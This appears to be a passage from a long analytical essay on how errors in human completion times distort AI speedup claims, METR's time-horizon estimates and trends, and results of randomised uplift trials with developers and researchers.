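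These more cautious speedups have errors in both directions. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would get quicker at reviewing and learn to ask for better drafts, and that the formula omits the review that human work often needs too. Accounting for these would make the speedups larger. The formula also omits the damage from disastrous mistakes that the reviewer doesn't catch, which would make them smaller.

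If OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.2 used the 404 minutes, a speedup of just over 11 implies that the model took a little under 37 minutes per task, about eight times as long as GPT-5. OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at the highest reasoning effort available in ChatGPT Pro, with tools that GPT-5 lacked. Its work won or tied in 70.9% of comparisons. By the same formula and with the same review time, an expert who asked for one draft would be roughly 1.5 times as fast as without the model (1.2 times if ties count as failures), and an expert who kept asking would be roughly twice as fast.

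GPT-5.2 therefore has a much lower simple speedup than GPT-5 but would probably save an expert more time. The human time could have been the same in both announcements. OpenAI gave the newer model more time to work, which reduced the ratio and probably contributed to the better results. Changing the prompt can also improve quality. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its files carefully for formatting errors, its win rate against the same human work rose by five percentage points.

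### Faster than which alternative?

Even an accurate baseline is only useful to someone who would otherwise do the task the way the baseline participants did. A hypothetical consultant needs six hours to write a report without AI, four hours with last year's AI, and two hours with today's. A new agent takes a few minutes, plus an hour for the consultant to check its work. Including the checking, the agent is nearly six times as fast as the consultant without AI, nearly four times as fast as with last year's AI, and nearly twice as fast as with today's.

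An economist who wants to know how much AI has changed this work needs the six-hour baseline. If the firm's staff already use today's AI, the firm needs the two-hour baseline to decide whether to buy the agent. A government office that wants to know how much a new model adds to a risk may need the four-hour baseline, because people already have last year's AI. A baseline from before AI suits only the economist's question, but a company can quote the speedup over that baseline to all three.

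This matters to someone upgrading from one model to another. In GDPval's figures, an expert who already uses o3 for first drafts is 1.08 times as fast as an expert without AI, and one who uses GPT-5 is 1.12 times as fast. Switching from o3 to GPT-5 therefore makes the expert about 4% faster, or about 9% faster with repeated drafts, a gain that GPT-5's simple speedup of 90 does not measure.

Prices have the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues propose a measure called autoflation, which is how much the cost of completing all their projects falls if a client always picks the cheapest acceptable option, human or AI. It keeps human prices fixed at what freelancers reported. Suppose a freelancer charged $200 for a logo in 2021, and an AI agent now makes an acceptable one for $20. Measured against the old price, the cost has fallen by 90%. But if freelancers who use AI now charge $80, a client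 who switches to the agent today saves 75%. The researchers warn that the old prices are probably too low because they don't include inflation. AI could also have lowered prices by making production cheaper, so the old prices may be too high for some kinds of work.

An evaluator could avoid old baselines by asking people to compare a model with their current colleagues. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Opus 4.6, after the model reached the ceiling on most of the company's tests of autonomous work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

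The survey used a current alternative but measured it badly. It relied on opinions, which can be less informative than an older measurement even when they are up to date. The lowest answer that employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, which doesn't distinguish 1% from 49%. Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests, but thought the survey gave little evidence for this. It also doubted that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

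### When an old baseline is the best one available

An old baseline can also be better than a new one for comparing a model with people working without AI. Old baselines may be the only usable ones, since some developers now refuse to take part in studies that might require them to work without AI. Those who agree may be out of practice. A programmer who has let a model write most of their code for two years could be slower without it than they were in 2022. A new timing would then include the effect of lost practice, and the old one would be closer to how people worked before AI.

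This argument only holds for baselines whose participants demonstrably worked without AI. There is fairly good evidence of this for METR's HCAST times, because reviewers could watch recordings of participants' screens and exclude those who broke the rules. There is no such evidence for the RE-Bench scores. The Remote Labor Index probably includes some work done with AI and some done without it. Freelancers probably made little use of generative AI in projects they finished before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the researchers know the completion dates of at least some projects. They could report the automation rate for the older projects separately, though the sample would be small and the types of work might differ. For GDPval, OpenAI would have to ask the experts when they did the original work and which tools they used.

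## How timing errors pass into speedups, time horizons and trends

The effect of wrong human times depends on how the errors are distributed across tasks. If every stored time in a suite is twice as long as it should be, speedups and time horizons double, but the growth rate of time horizons doesn't change. Random errors partly cancel across tasks. If the times are accurate for short tasks but not for long ones, the measured growth rate is wrong too.

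### When every time is off by the same factor

If all the stored times are c times too long, every speedup is c times too large and every horizon is c times too long.

The growth rate is unaffected. If horizons double every d months, the horizon after m months is

h(m) = h(0) × 2^(m/d)

A timing error that multiplies every time horizon by c changes the starting value h(0) but not the doubling time d. It also shifts the date at which models reach a given task length by d × log₂(c) months.

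If a model has a 12-hour horizon and horizons double every four months, reaching 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, takes 3.8 doublings, or about 15 months. If the stored times are all twice as long as they should be, the model's real horizon is six hours and it takes 19 months. Even a tenfold error would add only 13 months. This helps explain why METR's January 2026 note puts most weight on the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the projected date for month-long tasks (2030), and much less on the exact horizon of any one model.

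In a reanalysis published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler tested how far the horizons can move. The analysis accounted for failed attempts, the small number of attempts per task, and the tasks with estimated times, and calculated the resulting uncertainty in the horizons and doubling times. A systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's figure for that spread, a standard deviation of 0.78 in natural logarithms, implies almost the same factor, since exp(0.78) is 2.2.

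A horizon estimated at four hours could therefore be 1.7 or 9.2 hours, depending on whom the evaluator recruited. An error of this size, a factor of 2.3, is plausible because about one successful attempt in six is faster than the typical one by at least that much. If the horizon doubles every four months, that factor equals nearly five months of progress.

Counting failed human attempts had a smaller effect. The rise of 28 to 47% equals 1.4 to 2.2 months of progress at the same rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so an estimate of four months would stay between about 3.6 and 4.4 months.

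### When the errors are random

Random errors can make a single task's speedup unreliable. About 80% of METR's estimated times are within a factor of four of the task's length, so a speedup of 12 based on one estimate could easily be 3 or 48. Over 25 tasks with independent errors of that size, the geometric mean of the speedups would usually be within about 30% of the true value.

Timing errors distort an ordinary average more, because overestimates add more than underestimates take away. If one estimate is four times too long and another four times too short, two true speedups of 12 become 48 and 3, which average 25.5. For log-normal errors with standard deviation s, the average speedup over many tasks is too large by a factor of exp(s²/2). In its March 2026 analysis, METR put s at 1.05 for estimated times, which would inflate the average by 74%. With four timed attempts per task, s is 0.39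 and the inflation is 8%.

Random timing errors mainly flatten the curve used to estimate a time horizon. Suppose a model has a true horizon of two hours. It succeeds on a one-hour task that the suite lists as eight hours, and fails on a four-hour task listed as 30 minutes. Both results make its success seem to depend less on task length than it does, which lowers β, the steepness of the curve.

Random errors in task times may hardly change the 50% horizon, h, because errors in the two directions roughly balance. They do change the 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope of the fitted logistic curve. If h is two hours and noise lowers β from 1 to 0.8, the model's 80% horizon drops from 30 minutes to 21.

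ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. This increase looks small, even with such noisy times, because the intervals were already very wide due to the choice of tasks. The squares of independent uncertainties add, so a 14% widening means the uncertainty from the human times is roughly half as large as the uncertainty METR already reported.

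### Why the best models are a special case

The two kinds of mistake stop balancing out among the longest tasks in METR's suite. The suite has no tasks over 30 hours, and many of the longest recorded times are probably overestimates. A model that completes an overestimated task gets credit for longer work than it did, and the suite has no tasks long enough to reveal the mistake.

In the March 2026 analysis, METR used a technique called SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate") to try to estimate the size of this bias for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon. METR added extra random errors to the human times, simulating 200 datasets for each level of noise, and recorded how much the horizon rose. It then extrapolated back to estimate what the horizon would be without any noise.

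The analysis also varied other choices:

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Cap all human times at 8 hours | roughly 10 to 11 h |
| Treat every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Correct for noise with SIMEX | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only private tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Use only private tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

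The SIMEX correction is very uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contain, the horizon rose by 0% to 150%. For the best models, METR couldn't rule out either no correction or a 60% reduction. But the direction makes sense, and four different curve shapes gave similar corrected horizons, between 6 h 49 min and 7 h 51 min. For models before Opus 4.5, the correction hardly changed the 50% horizon.

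In the third row, the model's horizon gets shorter even though its record on short tasks improves. The logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, so a few such failures make the whole fitted curve shallower and move its 50% point to longer tasks. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and shortens the horizon.

Listing a human time that is too short can make a model's time horizon too long when that horizon is near the length of the suite's longest tasks. If a task takes people two hours but the suite lists it as ten minutes, a model's failure on it looks like a failure on trivial work. That flattens the fitted curve of success against task length, which may raise the horizon.

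The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Their human time is set at eight hours because that was the time limit, so five tasks whose length nobody measured had a large influence on the headline figure. When METR asked about the result, Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks.

These biases also affect short-term trends. Suppose horizons rise from 1.5 to 12 hours in a year, which is three doublings of four months each. If noise has inflated only the last figure and the true value is 7.6 hours, there were 2.3 doublings, each taking about five months. Over the longer period since GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds, the same correction removes about two thirds of a doubling out of more than 14, so it barely changes the long-run rate.

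### When the error grows with task length

A different kind of error could distort even the long-run trend. Suppose the true human time is related to the stored time t by

true time = a × t^γ

Here a is a constant, and γ describes how the error changes with task length. If γ is 1, all the stored times are off by the same factor. The stored times of long tasks are too short relative to those of short tasks if γ is above 1, and too long if γ is below 1.

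A time horizon is measured in human time, so the same conversion applies to it. When the stored horizon doubles, the true horizon grows by a factor of 2^γ, which is γ doublings. The true doubling time is therefore the measured one divided by γ. For example, a measured doubling time of four months becomes 3.3 months if γ = 1.2 and five months if γ = 0.8.

The earlier sections give reasons to expect errors in both directions. Time limits cut off long attempts but not short ones, and only the stronger participants tend to succeed on hard tasks. Both effects push γ above 1. If specialists would save the most time on long tasks, as Witkin argues, that pushes γ below 1, to about 0.78 in the earlier example.

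METR's defence is that task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. This holds for the long-run trend but is much weaker over a short period, when the best models move through only a small part of that range. The table shows what the true doubling time would be if the measured one were four months.

| Error in long tasks, compared with short ones | Horizons grow 10,000-fold | Horizons grow 8-fold |
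|---|---|---|
| Stored times 4 times too long | 4.7 months | 12 months |
| Stored times 2 times too long | 4.3 months | 6 months |
| No difference | 4 months | 4 months |
| Stored times 2 times too short | 3.7 months | 3 months |
| Stored times 4 times too short | 3.5 months | 2.4 months |

A doubling time of four months means an eightfold rise in a year. If a twofold overestimate built up over that year, the true rise would be fourfold, which is a doubling time of six months. The same error would be barely noticeable in the trend since 2019.

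ErnestScribbler says the doubling time might change if stronger participants did the harder tasks, but the reanalysis couldn't test for this bias. Only METR has the data needed to test it, and ErnestScribbler asked METR to release them. If the same people had been timed on tasks of every length, an analyst could see whether those who finished the long tasks were also unusually fast on the short ones. Until someone checks this, the finding that doubling times change by less than 10% covers only the errors ErnestScribbler could simulate.

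### Estimated times for the longest tasks

Errors that depend on task length are most likely where evaluators switch from measuring completion times to estimating them. Estimates made up 12% of METR's original suite and 29% of the larger one, including most of the tasks of eight hours or more.

According to METR's March 2026 analysis, when nobody attempted a task or nobody succeeded at it, a researcher estimates how long it would take a human, in some cases after consulting an expert. The standard deviation is 1.05 for an estimate and 0.78 for a single timed attempt, so an estimate has 1.8 times the variance of one timed attempt and more than seven times the variance of an average of four.

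METR could check its estimates only on tasks that somebody later completed. The tasks that nobody completed may be harder to estimate, and nobody knows whether the estimates for them are systematically too high or too low. A systematic error would be a bigger problem than random noise, because averaging over more tasks wouldn't remove it.

This is the basis of Tom Cunningham's concern about the apparent speed-up in 2025. Horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months between METR's paper and its January 2026 note, which implies a doubling time of 3.5 months. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would have grown only 2.4-fold. For the whole acceleration to be an illusion, the newest horizons would have to be overstated by a factor of about 2.5 relative to those from nine months earlier.

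An error that large is possible but would require the estimates to be heavily biased in one direction. In APEX-Agents, the one benchmark discussed earlier with a direct comparison of estimated and actual times, the estimates were 24% too long. An overestimate of that size would turn a 3.5-month doubling time into roughly four months, still much shorter than seven months. When METR capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR concludes that egregious overestimates of the longest tasks aren't driving the long horizons. However, the cap would not correct an error such as a two-hour task that METR listed as six hours.

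*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) is a good example of how to use such figures. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally, partly because many of the long tasks have guessed times. But the model solved 14 of the suite's 19 software tasks with human times over eight hours at least some of the time. Because of this, Cotra abandoned the January forecast and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

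This reasoning doesn't depend on accurate human times. Even if all 19 estimates were double the true times, the model would still have solved many tasks that take people more than four hours. It does assume that the scoring is right and that the tasks are reasonably typical of long software work.

Cotra also doubts whether one person's working time is the right measure for very long tasks. A school test with a hundred questions may take nearly an hour, but it consists of a hundred 30-second tasks. Similarly, many software projects that would take one person months can be split into pieces of a few weeks that a team would do in parallel. One person's working time overstates the difficulty of such projects, probably by more as they get longer. Cunningham has suggested instead using the calendar time that a large team would need.

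Timing errors are becoming a more pressing concern as evaluators add longer tasks. If the estimated times for the very long tasks in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues are consistently too high or too low, the newest part of the trend will be biased in the same direction, even if every older time is accurate.

The update also includes tasks that test judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both findings are about the quality of the work, so errors in human completion times can't distort them, but they do depend on the scorers' judgement.

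METR has found similar growth in time horizons in several other domains, which offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to. In the comments under the Transformer essay, Witkin replied that many of those benchmarks also use guessed human times, have similarly unrealistic tasks, and are targets for AI companies' training, so their errors are correlated. This is a fair point about the length of the horizons. But guessed times would produce the same false growth rate everywhere only if their errors changed with task length in the same way across quite different kinds of work. A shared error could more simply come from companies training on all of the benchmarks.

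### A stretch of the scale where time says little about difficulty

Even when human times are perfectly accurate, a task that takes people ten times as long isn't always much harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian examined this with METR's 228 tasks and results from 26 models. They replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a spline, a curve that can be steep in some places and flat in others, and required only that difficulty never falls as human time rises.

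One version of the analysis also uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task from which models succeeded at which tasks. A task's estimated difficulty can therefore be higher or lower than expected from its human completion time.

The resulting curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes a tenfold jump much easier there than at longer times. Elsewhere the curve is nearly straight.

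To test the flexible curve, Nguyen and Fithian fitted it on some groups of tasks and predicted the models' success on others. The curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For most individual models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest models the curves nearly coincide.

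Nguyen and Fithian assume for this purpose that the human times are sound, so they don't ask whether timing errors helped create the flat stretch. Such errors could have contributed. On short tasks, participants spent much of their time on instructions and submission. If reading time accounts for much of the recorded difference between a 5-minute task and a 15-minute task, there is little reason for the longer task to be harder for a model. Random timing errors would also flatten the curve. The flat stretch may equally reflect the kinds of task that happen to have those lengths.

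Another result suggests that METR's horizons may work better as a general index of ability than as a measure of time. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the flexible curve's horizons did. An ability score depends on a model's results across all the tasks, so a flat stretch in one part of the suite hardly affects it. But converting a score into "30 minutes of human work" depends on the human times in that part of the suite.

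Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relationship could become flat or unusually steep again for tasks longer than those in the suite. The present data can't show whether it will. A future jump in horizon from 50 to 500 hours might be a huge advance or a fairly small one, even if evaluators know exactly how long the tasks take people.

### Which claims tolerate a flawed baseline

In the table below, d is the measured doubling time, and c and γ describe the errors as before.

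| Claim | All times c times too long | Random errors | Error grows with task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A has a longer horizon than model B | No effect | Can reverse a close result | No effect |
| A's horizon is 3 times B's | No effect | Larger effect near the end of the suite | The true ratio is 3^γ |
| Horizons double every d months | No effect | Small over six years, larger over one | The true figure is d/γ |
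| Models will reach month-long tasks by a certain date | Date is d × log₂(c) months too early | Can bring the date forward | Both the starting point and the rate are wrong |
| This model has a 12-hour horizon | True horizon is 12/c hours | Probably too long near the end of the suite | Depends on a and γ |
| This model is 12 times faster than an engineer | True speedup is 12/c | Large for one task, smaller over many | Depends on the task's length |

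Timing errors affect the ranking of models least. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) estimated time horizons from models' results on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, using both METR's curve and one in which success falls exponentially as human time rises. The two curves ranked the models very similarly, but the horizons they produced agreed only roughly in size. The paper warns that the horizons depend on the choice of human baseline and the family of tasks, so they aren't fixed properties of a model.

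Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, goes further and argues that benchmark data may support only rankings. On this view, a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how many times better, so it can't show whether progress is speeding up. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is a good example of Lewis's point. But a growth rate in human time is still meaningful if readers take it literally, as the rate at which task length increases, rather than as a measure of how fast some underlying ability is growing.

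Forecasts are much less certain than the trends they extend. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four plausible growth curves to METR's data. The curves fit about equally well and were similar for past dates, but their forecasts differed widely. More accurate human times for the existing tasks might narrow the range of forecasts a little, but they couldn't show which curve is right.

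A timing error can make a model appear to cross a fixed threshold late even when the growth rate is measured correctly, yet claims about thresholds and trends are easy to confuse. Suppose a company promises extra safety measures once a model's horizon reaches 40 hours of an experienced engineer's work. If the stored times are half as long as such engineers need, a model with a measured horizon of 20 hours has already reached the threshold. If horizons double every four months, the company would act four months late.

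## What uplift studies show about comparison groups

Researchers can avoid most of the problems with reusing previously recorded times by timing people with and without AI in the same study. Uplift studies do this to measure how much access to AI changes what people achieve or how fast they work. The comparison group is usually a concurrent control, meaning it works during the same period and under the same conditions as the group with AI. A reused human baseline is a historical control, which is a comparison group taken from an earlier study.

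### What random assignment removes

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets AI or, in some designs, which of a person's tasks they do with AI, so neither side of the comparison is systematically more skilled, better paid or more familiar with the code. Suppose a company's engineers would take three hours to finish a job without AI and one hour with it. A trial instead uses contractors, who take twice as long in both cases (six hours and two hours) because the code is new to them. The contractors' times are wrong for the company's engineers, but AI makes both groups three times as fast.

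In the equation for the stored time, the terms for expertise, context, incentives, time limits and changes since collection now add the same amount to both log times, so they cancel when an analyst subtracts one log time from the other. The noise remains, but a larger sample reduces it.

This only works for errors that affect both sides by the same factor. A four-hour time limit would stop many of the contractors without AI and few of those with it, so the speedup would look too small. The effect of AI can also depend on who uses it. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, one issue took a contractor 93 minutes and a maintainer five. An AI tool that explains an unfamiliar project could save the contractor more than an hour on that issue, but the maintainer at most five minutes. Even an accurate result from a trial with contractors can therefore be misleading about maintainers.

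Participants also know whether they have AI, because researchers can't give them a convincing placebo as they can in medical trials. People denied AI may work harder or less hard than usual, or refuse to take part.

### METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial for METR with the AI tools available between February and June of that year. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. Earlier research had mostly found that AI helps less experienced workers more, and few studies had looked at people this skilled.

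The developers first listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average. For each one, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI, and random assignment then determined whether they could use AI. Because they defined the tasks before the assignment, AI couldn't change what counted as a task. Studies that count lines of code don't have this protection, since AI may simply write longer code.

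When the rules allowed AI, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time with AI disallowed) − 1

so a negative S means that AI saves time. The result was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

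| Source | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' impression afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, but 80 minutes going by the developers' impression. They underestimated the time with AI by a factor of about 1.5, even though they had just done the work.

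The measured result also relies on self-reports, because the developers recorded their own times. But recording how long a task took is much easier than judging how long it would have taken under other conditions. Becker and colleagues also had screen recordings, and labelled 143 hours of them in detail to see how the developers spent their time.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including flaws in the experiment, and found evidence for five and against six. They warned that the result didn't rule out AI being useful elsewhere or later models speeding up the same developers. Much stronger tools have since replaced those in the trial, so the 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest.

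A repeat of the trial could have produced a different result even with no further progress in AI. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the trial, assuming that the effect of AI varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, repeat trials could find anything from a 55% cut in completion time to a 193% increase, and the probability of a slowdown was between 66% and 79%. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within one study, but it doesn't ensure that the result applies to other developers and projects.

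The gap between impressions and measurements is a more lasting finding, because people still rely on impressions. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR sees reasons to doubt that the increase is so large. If these workers overestimated as much as the developers in the trial did, a reported 1.4x could mean no gain.

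### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools. It collected data from 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explains why METR considered the results unreliable.

With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. The change from +19% to −18% isn't a clean measure of AI progress because it is a historical comparison, even though each number comes from a concurrent one. Six of the original 16 developers didn't return, the tasks were different, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. METR thinks that AI probably speeds developers up more than it did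 in early 2025, partly because participants said so, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the change.

The trial had several problems, and METR states the direction of the bias for only some of them:

| Problem | Effect on the measured speedup, according to METR |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect the most from AI decline to take part | Probably too small |
| Developers hold back tasks that they don't want to do without AI | Probably too small |
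| Lower pay | Likely made the selection of people and tasks worse |
| Developers run several AI agents at once | Times unreliable, no direction given |
| Developers leave some no-AI tasks unfinished | No direction given |
| The quality of the work differs with and without AI | No direction given |

METR considers the first two problems the most serious. More developers than before said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks of their own choosing. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

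Holding back tasks from a trial can hide most of AI's effect. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand or two hours with AI. The ten tasks take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a speedup of 1.9 times. If the developer holds back the long task, the trial will show no speedup.

The 1.9 may be too high, though, because without AI the developer might never have done the long task. If a feature is worth two hours of work but not 20, building it in two hours with AI doesn't save the developer 18 hours. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, also from May 2026, METR distinguishes uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in the value of the work, and shows that the three can differ a lot when people change what they work on.

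A reanalysis of the trial's data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), gives some idea of how much AI might have sped up the missing tasks. It estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference is in the direction METR suspected, but developers were still willing to risk doing these tasks without AI, so the data can't show how much time AI would have saved on the others.

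METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour while AI tools were improving, so the effects of the two changes are hard to separate. Some developers might have agreed to work without AI at the old rate but not at the new one. METR thinks that higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the refusals and that the pay cut contributed, but it had no comparison group on the old rate.

Running several agents at once makes a task's duration ambiguous. A developer might spend ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something else during the 40 minutes in between. The task took 50 minutes by the clock but only ten minutes of the developer's attention. If the same task takes 30 minutes by hand, working with AI is slower by the clock and three times as fast by attention. A developer who reports the full 50 minutes for each of several overlapping tasks also counts the same minutes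 more than once.

Unfinished tasks could bias the result further. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to the no-AI condition. If developers mostly abandon the tasks that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining no-AI times are too short and the speedup looks too small. Dropping failed attempts from a human baseline causes a similar bias.

METR considered several changes to the experiment's design. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI would reduce the incentive to hold back tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to take part, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. METR also considered giving everyone a fixed task, so that participants couldn't choose which work to submit.

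### Keeping AI out of the comparison group

Participants in a no-AI group also have to avoid AI throughout the study, which is hard when search engines put AI-written answers above their results. METR's 2025 trial banned generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but allowed search engines, which sometimes use AI in the background.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, set a stricter rule in a study linked to CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce a scientific paper's results by rerunning its code. People in the manual condition could use ordinary web searches and sites such as Stack Overflow, but not chatbots, coding assistants or the AI summaries in search engines.

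Five of the researchers were the participants. Each worked on ten papers, five with an AI agent and five without, for a total of 50 sessions. At least one person attempted each of the 20 papers with the agent, and at least one attempted it without. Because everyone worked in both conditions, differences in skill largely cancelled out. Nobody attempted a paper they had come across while choosing papers for the study. Using researchers as participants probably made the ban easier to enforce, but they knew what the study was testing, and five people with master's degrees in data science don't represent researchers in general.

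Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as those with the agent, with a rough 95% interval of 1.6 to 2.7 based on the standard error and the small number of participants. Five of the 25 manual sessions reached the three-hour limit, and none of the sessions with the agent did, so Nadgir and colleagues think the true speedup is larger. If those five sessions had each taken six hours, the ratio would be about 2.4.

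The agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, worked without help beyond the initial setup in 19 of its 25 sessions. In those sessions, the measured time was mostly the agent's working time, during which the person could have done something else. The saving in human attention may therefore be much larger than a factor of two. But the study had no independently verified answers, so a faster session didn't necessarily produce an equally good result.

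Larger trials can't supervise people this closely. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 social scientists access to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for two months. Anthropic recruited only researchers who hadn't yet adopted coding agents, and surveyed both those given access and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but didn't submit or post more papers.

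Many people in the control group used AI anyway, as the surveys show:

| Task | Used AI, given Claude Code | Used AI, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Suppose AI halves the time that data cleaning takes for anyone who uses it. The average time would fall by 17% in the group with access and by 12.5% in the control group, so the measured difference between the groups would be only about 5%.

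The trial is still useful for measuring how free access to one coding agent affects researchers who have been slow to adopt such tools, but it can't show what AI as a whole does for research. Regular use of coding agents among the quantitative social scientists in the survey rose from 20% in March 2026 to 40% in October, so the pool of people eligible for such a trial is shrinking and becoming less typical. Researchers who had already adopted agents produced more than the others, but they had chosen to adopt them, so they may have been more productive to begin with.

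*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) calls it "contamination" when people in the control group use AI that the study didn't give them. Its 33 guidelines also cover several related threats to a concurrent comparison. People with AI may pass on what they learn to colleagues without it, and participants may follow the rules less closely in one group than in the other. The guidelines recommend monitoring compliance and, where people work closely together, assigning whole teams or classes rather than individuals.

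The guidelines build on a framework by the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell, who also described two ways people react to being in a control group. Some try unusually hard to show that they don't need the treatment (compensatory rivalry), which makes AI look less useful. Others resent missing out and put in less effort, which makes AI look more useful. The METR developer who finished none of the no-AI tasks is closer to the second case.

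Model version drift, where a company updates its model during the study, affects only the group with AI. The guidelines advise researchers to pin the version, which means giving everyone the same fixed model throughout. METR's 2025 trial let developers choose their tools, so its 19% slowdown is an average over different models and ways of using them. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but a long trial may then measure a model that few people still use by the time it ends.

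The guidelines also set a strict standard for new claims, a p-value below 0.005. The CORE-Bench study meets it with 0.0018, but METR's 2025 trial doesn't, since its confidence interval implies a p-value of about 0.03. The standard guards only against chance, not the other threats, so meeting it doesn't make the CORE-Bench study, which had five participants, a better guide to software development than METR's trial. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

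People who run such trials regularly face these difficulties. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 practitioners in fields from biosecurity to education. The recurring problems included models that change quickly and participants whose starting point keeps shifting as they get used to AI.

### Comparing two models instead

METR's November 2026 pilot randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, instead of using a no-AI group. All participants had eight hours of active human time to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

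This design deals with the main problems of the earlier trial because participants didn't have to give up AI and couldn't hold back tasks. Measuring only active human time also reduces confusion about how to count hours when an agent is working alone.

The 1.8x speedup that METR found (about 4.4 hours with Fable 5 instead of eight with Opus 4.6) compares how long people needed to reach the same level of performance. The ratio can depend heavily on the level that researchers choose, because progress on such tasks often slows over time. Suppose people with an older model have cut a script's running time by 49% after six hours and by 50% after eight. If a newer model adds one percentage point at all times, its users reach 50% after six hours. The speedup is 1.3x, although the two groups' scripts are almost equally fast at any given time.

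Without a no-AI group, the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with working unaided. Its result would be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task and Fable 5 made them about 2.7 times as fast. It would also be 1.8 if Opus 4.6 slowed people down as much as early-2025 tools slowed METR's developers and Fable 5 made them only 1.5 times as fast.

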